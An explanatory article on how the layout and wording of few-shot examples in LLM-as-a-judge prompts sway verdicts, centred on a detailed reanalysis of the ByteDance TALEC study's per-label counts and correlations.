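# How the formatting of few-shot examples biases the verdicts of language models used as judges

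## Language models as graders and the examples in their prompts

Developers and researchers often use one large language model, called a judge, to grade another model's text. The judge receives the text with grading instructions and returns a verdict, which can be a label, a score or a preference. Many judge prompts also contain a few graded examples, known as few-shot examples or shots, to illustrate the standard the judge should apply. These examples can differ in ways unrelated to quality. If every rejected answer in the prompt comes with a comment that begins "However", the judge may respond to that wording as well as to the fault the comment describes.

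Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) gave the practice its usual name, "LLM-as-a-judge" (LLM stands for large language model), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. They found that GPT-4's preferences matched people's more than 80% of the time, about as often as people matched one another. Language models are appealing as graders largely because they cost less than people. Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026), in *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, point out that expert graders are slow and expensive, while older automatic measures, such as counts of the words an answer shares with a reference text, often miss meaning. In several cases, their best judging method did as well as a small group of non-expert graders for less than a thousandth of the money and time.

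Most judges do one of three tasks. Some label a single answer. The judge in *L2-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for second-language teaching, returns "true" or "false" for one criterion at a time. Others score a single answer, as in a template from *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) that uses a scale from 1 to 10 for helpfulness, accuracy and clarity. Still others choose the better of two answers or declare a tie. Results from one task may not hold for another. The survey *LLMs-as-Judges* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2024) notes that a judge may score one answer 5 and another 4, yet not choose the first when comparing them side by side.

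### The parts of a judge prompt

A typical prompt has an instruction ("decide whether this answer meets the criterion"), the criterion, any examples, the question, the answer to be graded, and a required format for the verdict. Some designers add a reference answer. The verdict needs a set format because software has to read it. The *L2-Bench* judge must output a single word, and if it outputs anything else, the software tries once more with an error message attached.

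In the simplest prompts that Dev and colleagues tested, the instruction and the scoring scale stay fixed for a whole benchmark, and only the question and the answer change. Examples are usually fixed too, so any effect they have on the verdict may apply to every answer in the batch, and grading more answers will not average it out.

Designers add examples mainly to teach criteria that a general-purpose model would not know. In *TALEC*, Zhang, Yuan and Zhao (2024) built a judge at ByteDance for text about cars, using the company's own labels, such as "stiffness" and "subject imprecision". They argue that even a human grader needs practice on concrete cases before applying such labels well. Examples can also calibrate a rating scale. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), the judge rates stories from 1 to 5 after seeing examples from a set that people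 had already rated.

Commercial tools can add corrected examples to a judge's prompt automatically. In LangSmith, made by the software company LangChain, a reviewer who disagrees with a judge's score can correct it and attach an explanation, and the tool then inserts the corrected case into the prompt. It uses five examples by default, picked at random if more exist. The examples all have the same fields, but the explanation is free text, in whatever form the reviewer typed it.

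Examples also set the form of the output, sometimes by accident. One prompt in *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (2026) tells the judge to begin with a short explanation and then rate the answer from 1 to 10. But its only graded example shows a query, a response and a score, with no explanation. A judge that copied the example would leave out the required explanation.

In tests, examples modestly improve a judge's verdicts. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested a judge on 819 decisions about student chemistry answers. Five examples raised its accuracy from 78.0% to 80.7%, with 54 decisions improving and 32 getting worse. Zheng and colleagues found that three examples raised the share of comparisons in which GPT-4 kept its preference after the two answers swapped places, from 65.0% to 77.5%. They still left examples out of their default prompt, partly because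 of cost and partly because they could not tell whether the examples would introduce new biases. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) found that seven examples raised a small Qwen 3 model's accuracy by 4.5 points but took about eight times the computation. Letting the same model reason before its verdict raised accuracy by 10.5 points with less than twice the computation.

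### Why the explanation usually comes first

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, given the prompt and everything it has written so far. If $x$ is the prompt and $y_1, \dots, y_T$ are the tokens of the reply, the probability of the whole reply is

$$P(y_1,\dots,y_T \mid x)=\prod_{t=1}^{T} P(y_t \mid x, y_1,\dots,y_{t-1}).$$

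A language model predicts each token only from the tokens before it, so a verdict can depend on the judge's written explanation only if the explanation comes first. *Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators* (2023) gives this as the reason for a template in which the judge explains before scoring. Reasoning that a model writes out before its verdict is called chain of thought.

Whether a judge gives its reasons before or after its score can change the score considerably. Chen, Chu and Nakayama (2024), in *LLM as a Scorer*, had four GPT models rate sets of dialogues from 1 to 10, with 10 for severe problems. In one setting, gpt-4-0613 averaged 5.34 when it gave reasons first and 3.26 when it gave the score first, although the reasons were similar. The order made little difference to the scores of a later GPT-4 version. The experiment had no human scores for comparison, so it does not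 show which order is more accurate. However, *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (2026) reports closer agreement with human annotators when the judge gave its score before its explanation.

The same arithmetic applies within the explanation, because its first words become part of the context for all the later ones. Some first words limit what is likely to follow much more than others do.

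### One small prompt, written twice

In the invented prompt below, a judge has to detect refusals, a task taken from a sample prompt in the paper by Zhang and colleagues.

> Read the question and the answer. Decide whether the answer is a refusal, meaning that it declines or evades a request it could have met. Explain your reasoning, then write REFUSAL or NO REFUSAL on the last line.

Two graded examples follow this instruction. The table gives two versions of their explanations.

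| | Passing example | Failing example |
|---|---|---|
| Question | How often should I change the engine oil? | How often should I rotate the tyres? |
| Answer | Every 15,000 km or every 12 months, whichever comes first. | I am unable to discuss car maintenance. |
| Explanation, matched version | The question calls for a service interval. The answer gives one, in kilometres and in months. | The question calls for a service interval. The answer declines to discuss maintenance and gives none. |
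| Explanation, mismatched version | The question calls for a service interval. The answer gives one, in kilometres and in months. | However, the question calls for a service interval. The answer declines to discuss maintenance and gives none. |
| Verdict | NO REFUSAL | REFUSAL |

In the matched version, the two explanations share their first nine words and differ at the tenth, "gives" or "declines". Someone who saw only the first word, "The", would have an even chance of guessing the verdict. In the mismatched version, explanations for REFUSAL always begin with "However" and those for NO REFUSAL always begin with "The", so the first word is enough to predict the verdict. The opening is a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the examples but has no bearing on whether a new answer is a refusal.

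A harder case for the judge is the reply "Intervals differ between engines, so check your handbook, though many cars need new oil once a year." It sends the user elsewhere but also answers the question, and a careful grader would weigh one against the other. A judge that follows the matched pattern starts by writing what the question calls for, while one that follows the mismatched pattern must choose between "The" and "However" before it has written anything about the case. If it writes "However", and if $P(\text{REFUSAL} \mid x, \text{However})$ is close to 1, the rest of the explanation can have little effect on the verdict.

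A judge that gives its verdict first has already processed the answer it is grading, because that answer is in the prompt, so a capable judge could still choose the right verdict most of the time. But it makes that choice without the help of its own written reasoning. This loss is probably smaller for models that reason at length before they begin the visible reply. Experiments are needed to show whether real judges behave this way, and Zhang and colleagues reported that layout did matter for theirs.

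### Four things that can vary

Four properties of a set of examples could sway a judge: layout, wording, label balance and order. Layout covers the order of the parts within an example, the way the example opens, its structure and its markup, but not what it says. Putting the verdict above the explanation in only the failing example would change the layout. Wording is the choice of words, and the most relevant here are adversatives, or contrast words ("but", "however", "although"). Label balance is the share of each verdict among the examples, which is even in the table and would become three to one if the designer added two more refusals. Order is the sequence in which the examples appear, and swapping the two columns changes only the order.

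Opening a failing explanation with "However" changes both its layout and its wording. To separate the two, a designer could move "however" to the middle of the explanation ("the answer, however, declines"), which keeps the contrast word and restores the matched opening. The designer could also open the explanation with "On inspection", which changes the opening without signalling contrast.

Experiments seldom isolate one property of the examples. Ahmad, Ahmed and Citi (2026) studied label balance in *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt*. They varied the share of accepted answers from one in four to three in four and held the order of the examples fixed, because earlier work had found that order alone could move a model's accuracy by up to 30 points. Even so, the set with the most acceptances also had a different mix of question types, and they needed further comparisons to argue that the mix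 was not responsible. Rao and Callison-Burch's software balances the verdicts among the examples so that the judge does not infer from them how common each verdict should be.

*L2-Bench* compares a prompt that requires only a verdict with one that adds definitions of pass and fail, a written critique before the verdict and three worked examples. The three judge models agreed with human graders on 88.7% to 91.1% of decisions with the shorter prompt and 82.8% to 85.4% with the longer one. Because the additions were tested together, we can't tell whether the drop came from the critique, the examples or the balance of the examples, two of which were passes and one a fail.

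### Measures of agreement

Studies of judges report several measures of how well verdicts match human ones. For labels, all of them come from a table of counts. Suppose people and a judge both check 100 answers for refusals:

| | People found a refusal | People found none |
|---|---|---|
| Judge flagged a refusal | 8 | 4 |
| Judge flagged none | 2 | 86 |

Accuracy is the share of answers on which the two agree, here 8 plus 86 out of 100, or 94%. It makes a judge look better than it is when the fault is rare. A judge that never flagged anything would still score 90% on these answers.

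Precision is the share of the judge's flags that are right, 8 of 12, or 0.67. Recall is the share of real refusals that the judge catches, 8 of 10, or 0.80. F1 combines the two in a kind of average, the harmonic mean, which stays low if either one is low:

$$F_1=\frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}}\approx 0.73.$$

The judge that never flags a fault has a recall of zero. All three figures depend on what the judge is meant to detect. Here the target is faults, but some studies calculate precision and recall for detecting correct answers instead.

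Cohen's kappa corrects accuracy for agreement that would arise by chance. If $P_o$ is the observed agreement and $P_e$ the agreement to expect from two graders who flag at these rates but independently of each other, then

$$\kappa=\frac{P_o-P_e}{1-P_e}.$$

In the table, the judge flags 12% of answers and people flag 10%, so the agreement expected by chance is $P_e = 0.12 \times 0.10 + 0.88 \times 0.90 = 0.804$, and kappa is about 0.69. The judge that never flags an answer has a kappa of zero. Two human annotators in the study by Ahmad and colleagues also reached a kappa of 0.69, but with only 85% raw agreement, because their two labels were closer to equally common and chance agreement was therefore lower.

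*Beyond Case Law* (2026) compares a model judge with human graders on answers to legal questions and finds 88.3% agreement. The judge was stricter in nearly all the disagreements, rejecting an answer that people accepted in 10.8% of all cases and accepting one that people rejected in only 0.9%. Unevenly written examples might produce this kind of lean toward one verdict, which an accuracy figure alone would not show.

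Many studies compare a judge's scores with people's using Spearman correlation, which compares rankings. It is 1 if the judge and people put the answers in the same order, 0 if the two orders have no consistent relation, and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. If people give three answers 5, 4 and 2 and the judge gives them 4, 3 and 1, the correlation is 1, though the judge never gave the same score as people. In one of Rao and Callison-Burch's tests, a judge matched the human-style reference rating exactly in 38% to 58% of cases, depending on the criterion, with Spearman correlations of about 0.70 to 0.79. *Foundations of Proactive Agents* (2026) likewise finds two judges whose scores correlate strongly while their averages differ. If a set of examples made a judge one point harsher on every answer, and no score was cut off at the bottom of the scale, its Spearman correlation with people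 would not change.

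## The 2024 ByteDance study of example layout

The first known report that the layout of graded examples can sway a judge is in a paper that Zhang and colleagues posted in June 2024. It describes TALEC, a judge they built at the Chinese technology company ByteDance to grade text about cars. They set out to show that GPT-4 could learn a company's own criteria from examples in its prompt, without further training. They wrote the examples by hand and found that the judge picked up the examples' style as well as the grading standard. A short section of the paper compares examples in mixed layouts with examples in a uniform one.

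### The tasks and the scoring

The judge graded answers that language models had written for four tasks. In sentiment analysis, a model names the sentiment of a comment and gives a reason. In knowledge QA (question answering), it answers a factual question about cars. In search QA, it also receives material from a search engine and must base its answer on that material. In title generation, it writes a main title and a subtitle for an article, and both must meet detailed requirements.

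For each answer, the judge looked for faults from a list of ten.

| Fault label | What it covers | Score if present |
|---|---|---|
| Not meeting the requirements | The answer breaks an instruction | 0 |
| Incorrect answer or unrelated matching results | The information is wrong or does not fit the request | 0 |
| Refusal to answer | The model declines although it could answer | 0 |
| Untranslated text | Large parts are not in Chinese | 0 |
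| Confusing answers | Garbled text or stray code gets in the reader's way | 0 |
| External links or diversions | The answer links elsewhere or plainly sends the user away | 0 |
| Stiffness | The answer does not sound like a person | 1 |
| Repetitive expression | The answer repeats itself | 1 |
| Subject imprecision | The subject is unclear, or the answer is padded | 1 |
| Incomplete answers | Part of the request goes unanswered | 1 |

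Each task used seven or eight of these labels. Ordinary software checked word counts, because GPT-4 could not count words reliably.

An answer's final score is the lowest score among the faults the judge flags, and an answer with no flags gets the full score of 2. If $F$ is the set of flagged labels and $s_\ell$ is the score attached to label $\ell$, then

$$S=\min\big(\{2\}\cup\{s_\ell : \ell\in F\}\big).$$

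Under this rule, small errors on single labels add up. Suppose a judge checks eight labels and wrongly flags each one in 3% of faultless answers, independently of the others. About 22% of faultless answers would then lose at least one point, since $1-0.97^8\approx 0.22$. A set of examples that made the judge only slightly more likely to flag labels could therefore change the final scores considerably.

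Zhang and colleagues measured success by the Spearman correlation between the judge's final scores and human scores. Two people reviewed each answer blind. Disputed cases and a random sample of the rest then received further checks.

The authors used GPT-4 as the judge, choosing among three versions according to prompt length: gpt-4-0125-preview, gpt-4-0613 and gpt-4-32k-0613, a long-context variant of gpt-4-0613. According to *Deprecations*, OpenAI's list of models it is retiring, gpt-4-0125-preview shut down on 26 March 2026 and gpt-4-0613 was due to shut down on 23 October 2026. By November 2026, gpt-4-0613 was no longer on OpenAI's list of upcoming shutdowns. Repeating the study exactly through OpenAI's standard interface is therefore probably impossible now.

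### Writing and revising the examples

The authors split their data into "train", "eval" and "test" sets. For the prompt, they picked typical cases from the train set "by feeling" and wrote out what was wrong with each. They then ran the judge on the eval set, looked at where it went wrong, and added, deleted or rewrote examples. They repeated this until the eval results improved, and only then ran the final version on the test set. Every label had several passing and several failing examples of its own.

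The eval figures are probably flattering, because the authors revised the examples to suit those very answers. The test figures are the fairer measure.

A sample prompt in the paper covers the label "refusal to answer". It defines the fault and requires an analysis followed by a letter, A if the fault is present and B if it is not. In the failing example, a user wants a definition of "violent driving", and the model replies that the user has not provided a specific question. The graded explanation first restates the criterion: "The response must not overtly refuse or evade answering the question." It then quotes the reply's first sentence as evidence and concludes that the reply is a refusal. An explanation for a passing example could start with the same restatement.

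The answer to be graded in that prompt is a harder case. The user asks whether cars that meet an older emission standard may still drive on the road. The model replies that it can't give a definite answer because rules vary by region, and recommends checking the local rules.

### The proposed mechanism

The authors' account starts from imitation. The judge copies the form of its examples, including features that the designer never intended to teach.

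In the examples that Zhang and colleagues first wrote, the failing cases differed in form from the passing ones, with contrast words appearing early. A judge that imitates these examples in effect picks its verdict with its opening words, as in the mismatched refusal prompt earlier, and then writes an explanation to fit. Zhang and colleagues call this an "inversion of cause and effect". The output still looks like chain of thought, with the verdict after the reasons, but the reasons no longer contribute to the verdict.

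The argument can also take a more exact form. Let $w$ stand for the opening words of the explanation. The probability that the judge flags a fault is

$$P(\text{flag}\mid x)=\sum_{w}P(w\mid x)\,P(\text{flag}\mid x,w).$$

If only failing examples open with "However", then $P(\text{flag}\mid x,w)$ is close to 1 for that opening and close to 0 for any other. The sum then reduces to roughly $P(\text{However}\mid x)$, which makes the chance of a flag about the same as the chance of that first word. Many evaluation setups always take the most probable next word, so a 51% chance of "However" would produce a flag every time, regardless of what the judge might have identified later. If all the examples open alike, one opening has nearly all the probability, and the verdict depends on what the judge writes after it.

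The paper also describes a simpler way examples can do harm. If their explanations are short and informal, the judge may write similar ones and reach its verdict before it has examined the whole answer. This could happen without any contrast words, and even if passing and failing examples looked the same. A uniform layout removes the clue in the opening words, but it would not make brief explanations longer.

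The researchers inferred the mechanism from the judge's output and its agreement with people. They did not measure when the judge's verdict becomes fixed, which they could have done by, for instance, reading the probability of each label after the first few words.

### Three rules for writing examples

From this account Zhang and colleagues drew three rules for the explanations in a judge's examples:

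1. Restate the description of the label before judging.
2. Avoid words such as "and", "but" and "however" in the first half of the explanation.
3. Keep passing and failing examples consistent in format, especially in the first half.

All of these rules delay the point when a reader could guess the verdict. The list of words to avoid includes "and" as well as contrast words. The authors do not explain why, but a word that adds a further point may also reveal the verdict early. The rules also overlap, because beginning every explanation with the same description of the label automatically gives passing and failing examples the same opening.

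In a made-up example for the label "incomplete answers", a request asks for the price and the range of an electric car. Someone writing quickly might explain a failing response with "But the range is missing" and a passing one with "Both figures are there". Under the rules, both explanations would open with "The response must address every need in the request. This request has two, the price and the range." The failing one would continue "The response gives the price only", and the passing one "The response gives the price and the range". The judge would then write down what it needs to check before the last few words settle the verdict.

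### The layout comparison

To test the effect of a uniform layout, the authors ran the judge with two sets of examples. In what they call the arbitrary format, passing and failing examples followed no common pattern. In the standard format, they shared a pattern and used fewer contrast words. With both sets, the judge checked one label at a time and the examples didn't restate the criterion. The table gives the Spearman correlation with human scores.

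| Task | Eval, arbitrary | Eval, standard | Test, arbitrary | Test, standard | Change on test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment analysis | 0.9551 | 0.9553 | 0.9515 | 0.9658 | +0.0143 |
| Knowledge QA | 0.5242 | 0.4911 | 0.5459 | 0.4823 | −0.0636 |
| Search QA | 0.7946 | 0.8208 | 0.8140 | 0.8380 | +0.0240 |
| Title generation | 0.5350 | 0.6618 | 0.5729 | 0.6815 | +0.1086 |

Zhang and colleagues write that the standard format did better "across all tasks", but their own figures show that knowledge QA got worse on both the eval set and the test set.

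Only the change in title generation is large, and the paper reports no repeated runs or confidence intervals. The published accuracies imply test sets of 111 to 231 answers, enough for a rough check. By a common approximation, a correlation of 0.57 from the 231 answers in title generation has a 95% interval of about 0.48 to 0.65, and the 0.68 for the standard format lies just outside it. For knowledge QA, the interval around 0.55 runs from about 0.42 to 0.65, so a fall to 0.48 could easily be chance. The gains on sentiment analysis and search QA also lie within their intervals. This check is crude because it treats the second figure in each pair as exact and ignores that the study tested both formats on the same answers. Still, the study's evidence for an effect of layout comes mostly from title generation.

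Title generation also had plenty of room for improvement. Before the quality checks, the scores of different human reviewers correlated at 0.8772 on titles, far above the judge's 0.5729 with the arbitrary format. On sentiment analysis, reviewers correlated at 0.9054, and the judge was already at 0.9515 against the final human scores. So the small gain there doesn't tell us much about whether layout matters. (The two kinds of figure are not strictly comparable, since the judge was measured against scores that people had already checked and corrected.)

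The authors attribute the loss on knowledge QA to a single label, "incorrect answer or unrelated matching results". They guess that errors in these answers may be spread evenly through the text, so that examples would do little to help the judge find an error and uniform examples would restrict its search further. For example, a refusal usually appears in the first sentence, but a wrong tyre pressure could be in the fifth sentence of six, where a judge that has learned to quote the opening and conclude would miss it. This explanation is plausible, but the authors did not test it, and the judge's F1 for this label was nearly the same under both formats. Human reviewers also agreed least on knowledge QA, with a correlation of 0.6523.

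All these figures come from GPT-4. The authors also tried Qwen-72B-Chat, an open-weight model, as a judge with examples in its prompt, but did not repeat the layout comparison with it. Qwen did much worse than GPT-4, with test correlations of 0.7578 on sentiment analysis and 0.1392 on title generation.

Later work suggests that other judges may not react as GPT-4 did. In *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge*, Mehrabi, Aliannejadi and Siro (2026) tested nine prompting strategies, including examples, on four open-weight judges. The same change often moved different judges' scores in opposite directions. For instance, writing the instructions in the language of the graded text raised one judge's scores by 0.83 points on a five-point scale and lowered another's by 0.32. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) found that more detailed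 prompts with more examples rarely changed how accurately ten recent reasoning models judged whether an answer was correct. But the models' errors shifted toward strictness, as the share that came from accepting wrong answers rather than rejecting right ones fell by 28.9 percentage points. Neither study varied the layout of the examples, but if layout affects current judges, it may change their strictness more than their accuracy.

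### Restating the criterion, dividing the labels and grading without examples

The paper tests three further changes to the prompt, and the authors connect each one to how examples affect the judge. The main version of the prompt restates the criterion in every explanation, uses the standard format and checks one label at a time. The table compares it with three variants on the test set.

| Task | Without the restated criterion | Main version | All labels at once | Main version plus a judgment without examples |
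|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment analysis | 0.9658 | 0.9693 | 0.2905 | 0.9485 |
| Knowledge QA | 0.4823 | 0.5063 | 0.4251 | 0.7089 |
| Search QA | 0.8380 | 0.8487 | 0.4691 | 0.9438 |
| Title generation | 0.6815 | 0.9006 | 0.4296 | 0.9206 |

The authors began restating the criterion because the judge sometimes ignored its instructions when many examples separated them from the answer to be graded. For example, they had told it to disregard word counts, but it still marked answers down for their length. When each explanation began by repeating the label's description, the correlation for title generation rose from 0.6815 to 0.9006, about twice the gain from the standard format. Correlations for the other three tasks rose by 0.0035 to 0.024. On knowledge QA, even with the restated criterion, the correlation remained below the 0.5459 reached with the arbitrary format.

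It is unclear how much of the gain on titles comes from the reminder itself. Restating the criterion also gives every explanation the same opening and delays the verdict by a sentence or more, which should help if the proposed mechanism is right. The comparison is harder to interpret because Zhang and colleagues call the examples without the restated criterion "more informal" in the section on restating, but use the same run, with identical figures, as the standard format in the layout comparison. The examples in the main version may therefore have been tidier in other ways too.

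Checking one label at a time made the largest difference. With every label and all its examples in one prompt, the correlation on sentiment analysis was 0.2905, and the judge caught 12% of the wrong answers in that task. With a separate prompt for each label, the correlation was 0.9693, and the judge caught 88%. The length of the combined prompt was probably part of the problem, since a single example for article generation could run to 2,000 tokens. According to the paper, separate prompts cost ten times as much.

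They also report that separate prompts made knowledge QA worse, but this holds only for the eval set (0.5398 with all labels together, 0.4945 with separate prompts), and separate prompts did better on the test set. They again attribute the loss to imitation, arguing that a prompt about one label has a much more distinct format than a prompt about ten, so the judge copies it more readily and overlooks the content. If that is right, uniform formatting removes the clue that reveals the verdict but also gives the judge a clearer template to follow mechanically.

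Newer models seem to gain much less from grading each criterion in a separate prompt. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) had GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash grade nine sets of answers, both one criterion at a time and with all the criteria together. The two methods' accuracy was equal to within five points in 16 of the 27 comparisons, and 7 were inconclusive. Of the remaining 4, each method was more accurate in two. Grading one criterion at a time took 4.9 times as many requests but cost only 1.2 to 1.8 times as much. The prompts contained no examples, so separate prompts may still help when each criterion comes with several long examples.

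The last change deals with imitation most directly. The judge grades each answer twice, once with the examples in its prompt and once without them (a zero-shot judgment). Zhang and colleagues then put both results into a new prompt, together with the instructions and the examples, and ask the judge for a final verdict. The judge has no example layout to copy in the zero-shot judgment, so it may find faults there that it missed with the examples.

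On knowledge QA, the correlation rose from 0.5063 to 0.7089. Much of the trouble with that task had come from the judge wrongly flagging answers as incorrect. When it flagged an answer as incorrect, it was right only 17% of the time in the main version, compared with 44% with the zero-shot judgment. The correlation on search QA also rose, from 0.8487 to 0.9438. The authors write that every task improved, but sentiment analysis fell from 0.9693 to 0.9485 on the test set and also fell on the eval set, as did title generation.

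The judge may have improved on knowledge QA because the examples had been making it worse, but the gain could also come from having three attempts at each label, the last of which can compare the two earlier judgments. The paper has no control that combines two judgments made with the examples, which would be a fair comparison. It also does not report how GPT-4 did without examples, so we do not know whether the judge would have graded knowledge QA better that way.

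## A recount of the ByteDance results by label

A correlation doesn't show whether a judge became stricter or more lenient, or which faults it began to miss. Those questions require counts of the answers the judge flagged and the answers people had marked as faulty. Zhang and colleagues do not report these counts, but they can be calculated from the accuracy, precision, recall and F1 that the appendix gives for every label under both formats. All the counts and significance tests below were calculated this way and do not appear in the paper. They show that the judge's verdicts changed with its examples. They also suggest that in title generation, the task with the largest gain, Zhang and colleagues scored the two formats against different human labels.

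### From percentages to counts

Fazekas and Kovács (2023) describe the general method in *Testing the Consistency of Performance Scores Reported for Binary Classification Problems*. Only certain counts can produce a given set of rounded figures, so a program can try every combination and keep those that fit. If none fits, either the figures or the description of the experiment must be wrong. An earlier version of their test, applied to more than 100 papers on finding blood vessels in retinal images, showed that most of the papers ranked algorithms by figures that are not directly comparable.

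The first step is to work out the size of each test set from the reported accuracies. With the arbitrary format, the judge's accuracy on titles was 98.27% for "confusing answers" and 98.70% for "untranslated text", so its error rates were 1.73% and 1.30%. Each rate must correspond to a whole number of titles. The smallest test set that fits both rates has 231 titles, with 4 and 3 errors respectively, and the accuracies for the other six labels also fit this size. The same reasoning gives 137 answers for knowledge QA, 121 for search QA and 111 for sentiment analysis.

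If $N$ is the size of the test set and $A$ the accuracy, the judge gave $e=N(1-A)$ wrong verdicts, counting both false flags and missed faults. With $TP$ for the number of correct flags, F1 equals $2TP/(2TP+e)$, and so

$$TP=\frac{e\,F_1}{2(1-F_1)}.$$

Dividing $TP$ by precision gives the number of answers the judge flagged, and dividing it by recall gives the number that people marked as faulty.

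For the label "not meeting the requirements" in title generation, the judge had an accuracy of 0.6147 with the arbitrary format, which means 89 wrong verdicts. Its F1 of 0.6426 then implies that it correctly flagged 80 titles. From the precision of 0.7477 and the recall of 0.5634, it flagged 107 titles in total, and 142 were faulty. The table compares these counts with those for the standard format.

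| "Not meeting the requirements", titles, test set | Arbitrary | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Published accuracy | 0.6147 | 0.8615 |
| Published precision | 0.7477 | 0.9459 |
| Published recall | 0.5634 | 0.853 |
| Published F1 | 0.6426 | 0.8974 |
| Correct flags | 80 | 140 |
| False flags | 27 | 8 |
| Missed faults | 62 | 24 |
| Titles rightly left unflagged | 62 | 59 |
| **Titles the judge flagged** | **107** | **148** |
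| **Titles people marked as faulty** | **142** | **164** |

The counts reproduce every published figure except one, which differs only in the last digit. The paper gives 0.853, but 140 out of 164 is 0.8537, which rounds to 0.854.

### Different human labels in the two runs

The two numbers in the last row should match. If both runs used the same titles and human labels, changing the judge's examples could not change how many titles people had marked as faulty. The eval set has the same problem, with 143 faulty titles in one run and 163 in the other.

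The appendix reports seven runs, including those with Qwen-72B-Chat, and all except the one with the arbitrary format imply 164 faulty titles on the test set and 163 on the eval set. The authors do not mention a change. They may have corrected some human labels after this first run and never rescored it. A different selection of titles is less likely, because the fault counts for the other title labels agree between the runs wherever the figures allow a check.

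"Not meeting the requirements" has a score of 0, so relabelling a title can change its human score from 2 to 0. The two correlations for title generation in the main result therefore probably measure agreement with two different sets of human scores.

Precision and F1 also depend on how common a fault is. *Performance metrics in machine learning* (Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer, 2026) gives the example of a classifier that always catches 80% of positive cases and wrongly flags 10% of negative ones. Its precision falls from 0.889 to 0.008 as the share of positive cases falls from one half to one in a thousand. This effect is small in the ByteDance data. If 164 titles had been faulty in the arbitrary run and the judge's error rates had stayed the same, its precision would have risen from 0.75 to about 0.82 and its F1 from 0.64 to about 0.67, still well below the 0.95 and 0.90 in the standard run.

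Relabelling cannot account for the whole gain in any case. If 164 titles had been faulty all along, the judge, which flagged 107, would have missed at least 57, so its accuracy could not have exceeded 75%. If the correction added 22 faults to the original 142 and removed none, the maximum is 71%. Accuracy with the standard examples was 86%, higher than either limit.

The number of flags does not depend on the human labels at all, and it rose by 41. McNemar's test, which Baygin and colleagues recommend for comparing two sets of decisions on the same cases, can show whether such a rise could be chance. If $b$ titles were flagged only in the standard run and $c$ only in the arbitrary run, the statistic is

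$$\frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c},$$

and a value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. Here $b-c$ is 41. The paper does not say which titles the judge flagged in each run, so $b+c$ is unknown, but it cannot exceed 207. The statistic is therefore at least $41^2/207\approx 8.1$. The true value is probably far higher, because the lower bound assumes that the two runs disagreed on 207 of the 231 titles. Random variation in single verdicts would rarely produce such a lopsided change.

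### Labels with matching counts

The four tasks have 31 labels in total. For 25 of them, the scores from the two runs imply the same number of faults in the test set. The scores for "not meeting the requirements" in titles imply different numbers. The other five labels cannot be checked because the judge made no errors on them in at least one run, and a perfect score is consistent with any number of faults.

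The table shows four labels with matching counts. The figures in brackets are correct flags.

| Label | Set | Faulty | Flagged, arbitrary | Flagged, standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stiffness, titles | test | 25 | 13 (13) | 24 (22) |
| | eval | 8 | 11 (7) | 18 (8) |
| Incorrect answer, titles | test | 66 | 63 (50) | 52 (47) |
| | eval | 51 | 61 (45) | 50 (43) |
| Incorrect answer, knowledge QA | test | 11 | 36 (7) | 30 (6) |
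| | eval | 14 | 39 (13) | 31 (12) |
| Incomplete answer, knowledge QA | test | 65 | 31 (27) | 37 (34) |
| | eval | 54 | 34 (27) | 40 (33) |

The "stiffness" label for titles gives the best evidence in the study that the new examples helped. On the test set, the judge caught 22 of the 25 stiff titles instead of 13, but it also flagged two titles that weren't stiff. All 13 of the earlier flags were correct, so the two runs must share at least 10 flags. That means at most 14 flags were new and at most 3 were dropped, which puts McNemar's statistic at 7.1 or more. With 30 labels, though, a result that large will sometimes occur by chance, and the eval set gives weaker support. The judge flagged more titles there too, but only 8 titles in that set were stiff, and six of the seven extra flags were false. The judge seems to have become readier to call a title stiff, which helped on the test set,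 where stiff titles were common.

The judge became more lenient on "incorrect answer" in both tasks. In titles, this removed eight false flags and three correct ones on the test set. The judge became stricter on "incomplete answer" in knowledge QA, and nearly all the extra flags were correct.

The direction of the change thus varies by label. On the test set, the standard examples lowered the number of flags for 18 of the 30 labels, raised it for 8 and left it the same for 4 (where a score was perfect, the number of faults comes from another run). The proposed mechanism does not predict a single direction. If a judge's first word settles its verdict, the judge will flag too much for labels where "However" is a likely first word and too little for labels where it is not. A designer therefore could not correct for this by making the judge uniformly stricter or more lenient.

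But the changes were systematic. The number of flags changed on both the eval set and the test set for 22 of the 30 labels, and for 19 of those 22 it moved in the same direction. If the changes were only noise in single verdicts, the directions should match for about half. Something about the two sets of examples, or how they were run, pushed the verdicts on most of these labels in a consistent direction.

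It is less certain that the push made the judge more accurate. Across all 31 labels, wrong verdicts on the test set fell from 352 to 263, but the label with inconsistent human labels accounts for 57 of the 89-error drop. On the other 30 labels, errors fell from 263 to 231 out of 4,448 verdicts. Errors fell on 13 of these 30, rose on 9 and stayed the same on 8, which is weak evidence of a general improvement.

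The counts also cast doubt on Zhang and colleagues' explanation for the drop in correlation on knowledge QA. They attribute it to the "incorrect answer" label, on the theory that uniform examples made such errors harder to find. But wrong verdicts on that label fell from 33 to 29, and wrong verdicts across all eight labels fell from 88 to 79. The correlation can drop while errors decrease because the final score is the lowest score among the flagged labels. Removing a false flag doesn't change the final score if another flag has an equal or lower score, while adding one can lower a faultless answer's score from 2 to 0.

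### Testing the four correlations

Fisher's transformation offers a rough test of the headline correlations. It converts a correlation $r$ into $Z=\tfrac12\ln\frac{1+r}{1-r}$, which varies from sample to sample by about the same amount whatever the size of the correlation. For two independent samples of $n$ answers each, the test statistic is

$$z=\frac{Z_1-Z_2}{\sqrt{2/(n-3)}},$$

and a value beyond ±1.96 is significant at the 5% level.

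| Task | Answers | Arbitrary | Standard | z if independent | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment analysis | 111 | 0.9515 | 0.9658 | 1.31 | 0.19 |
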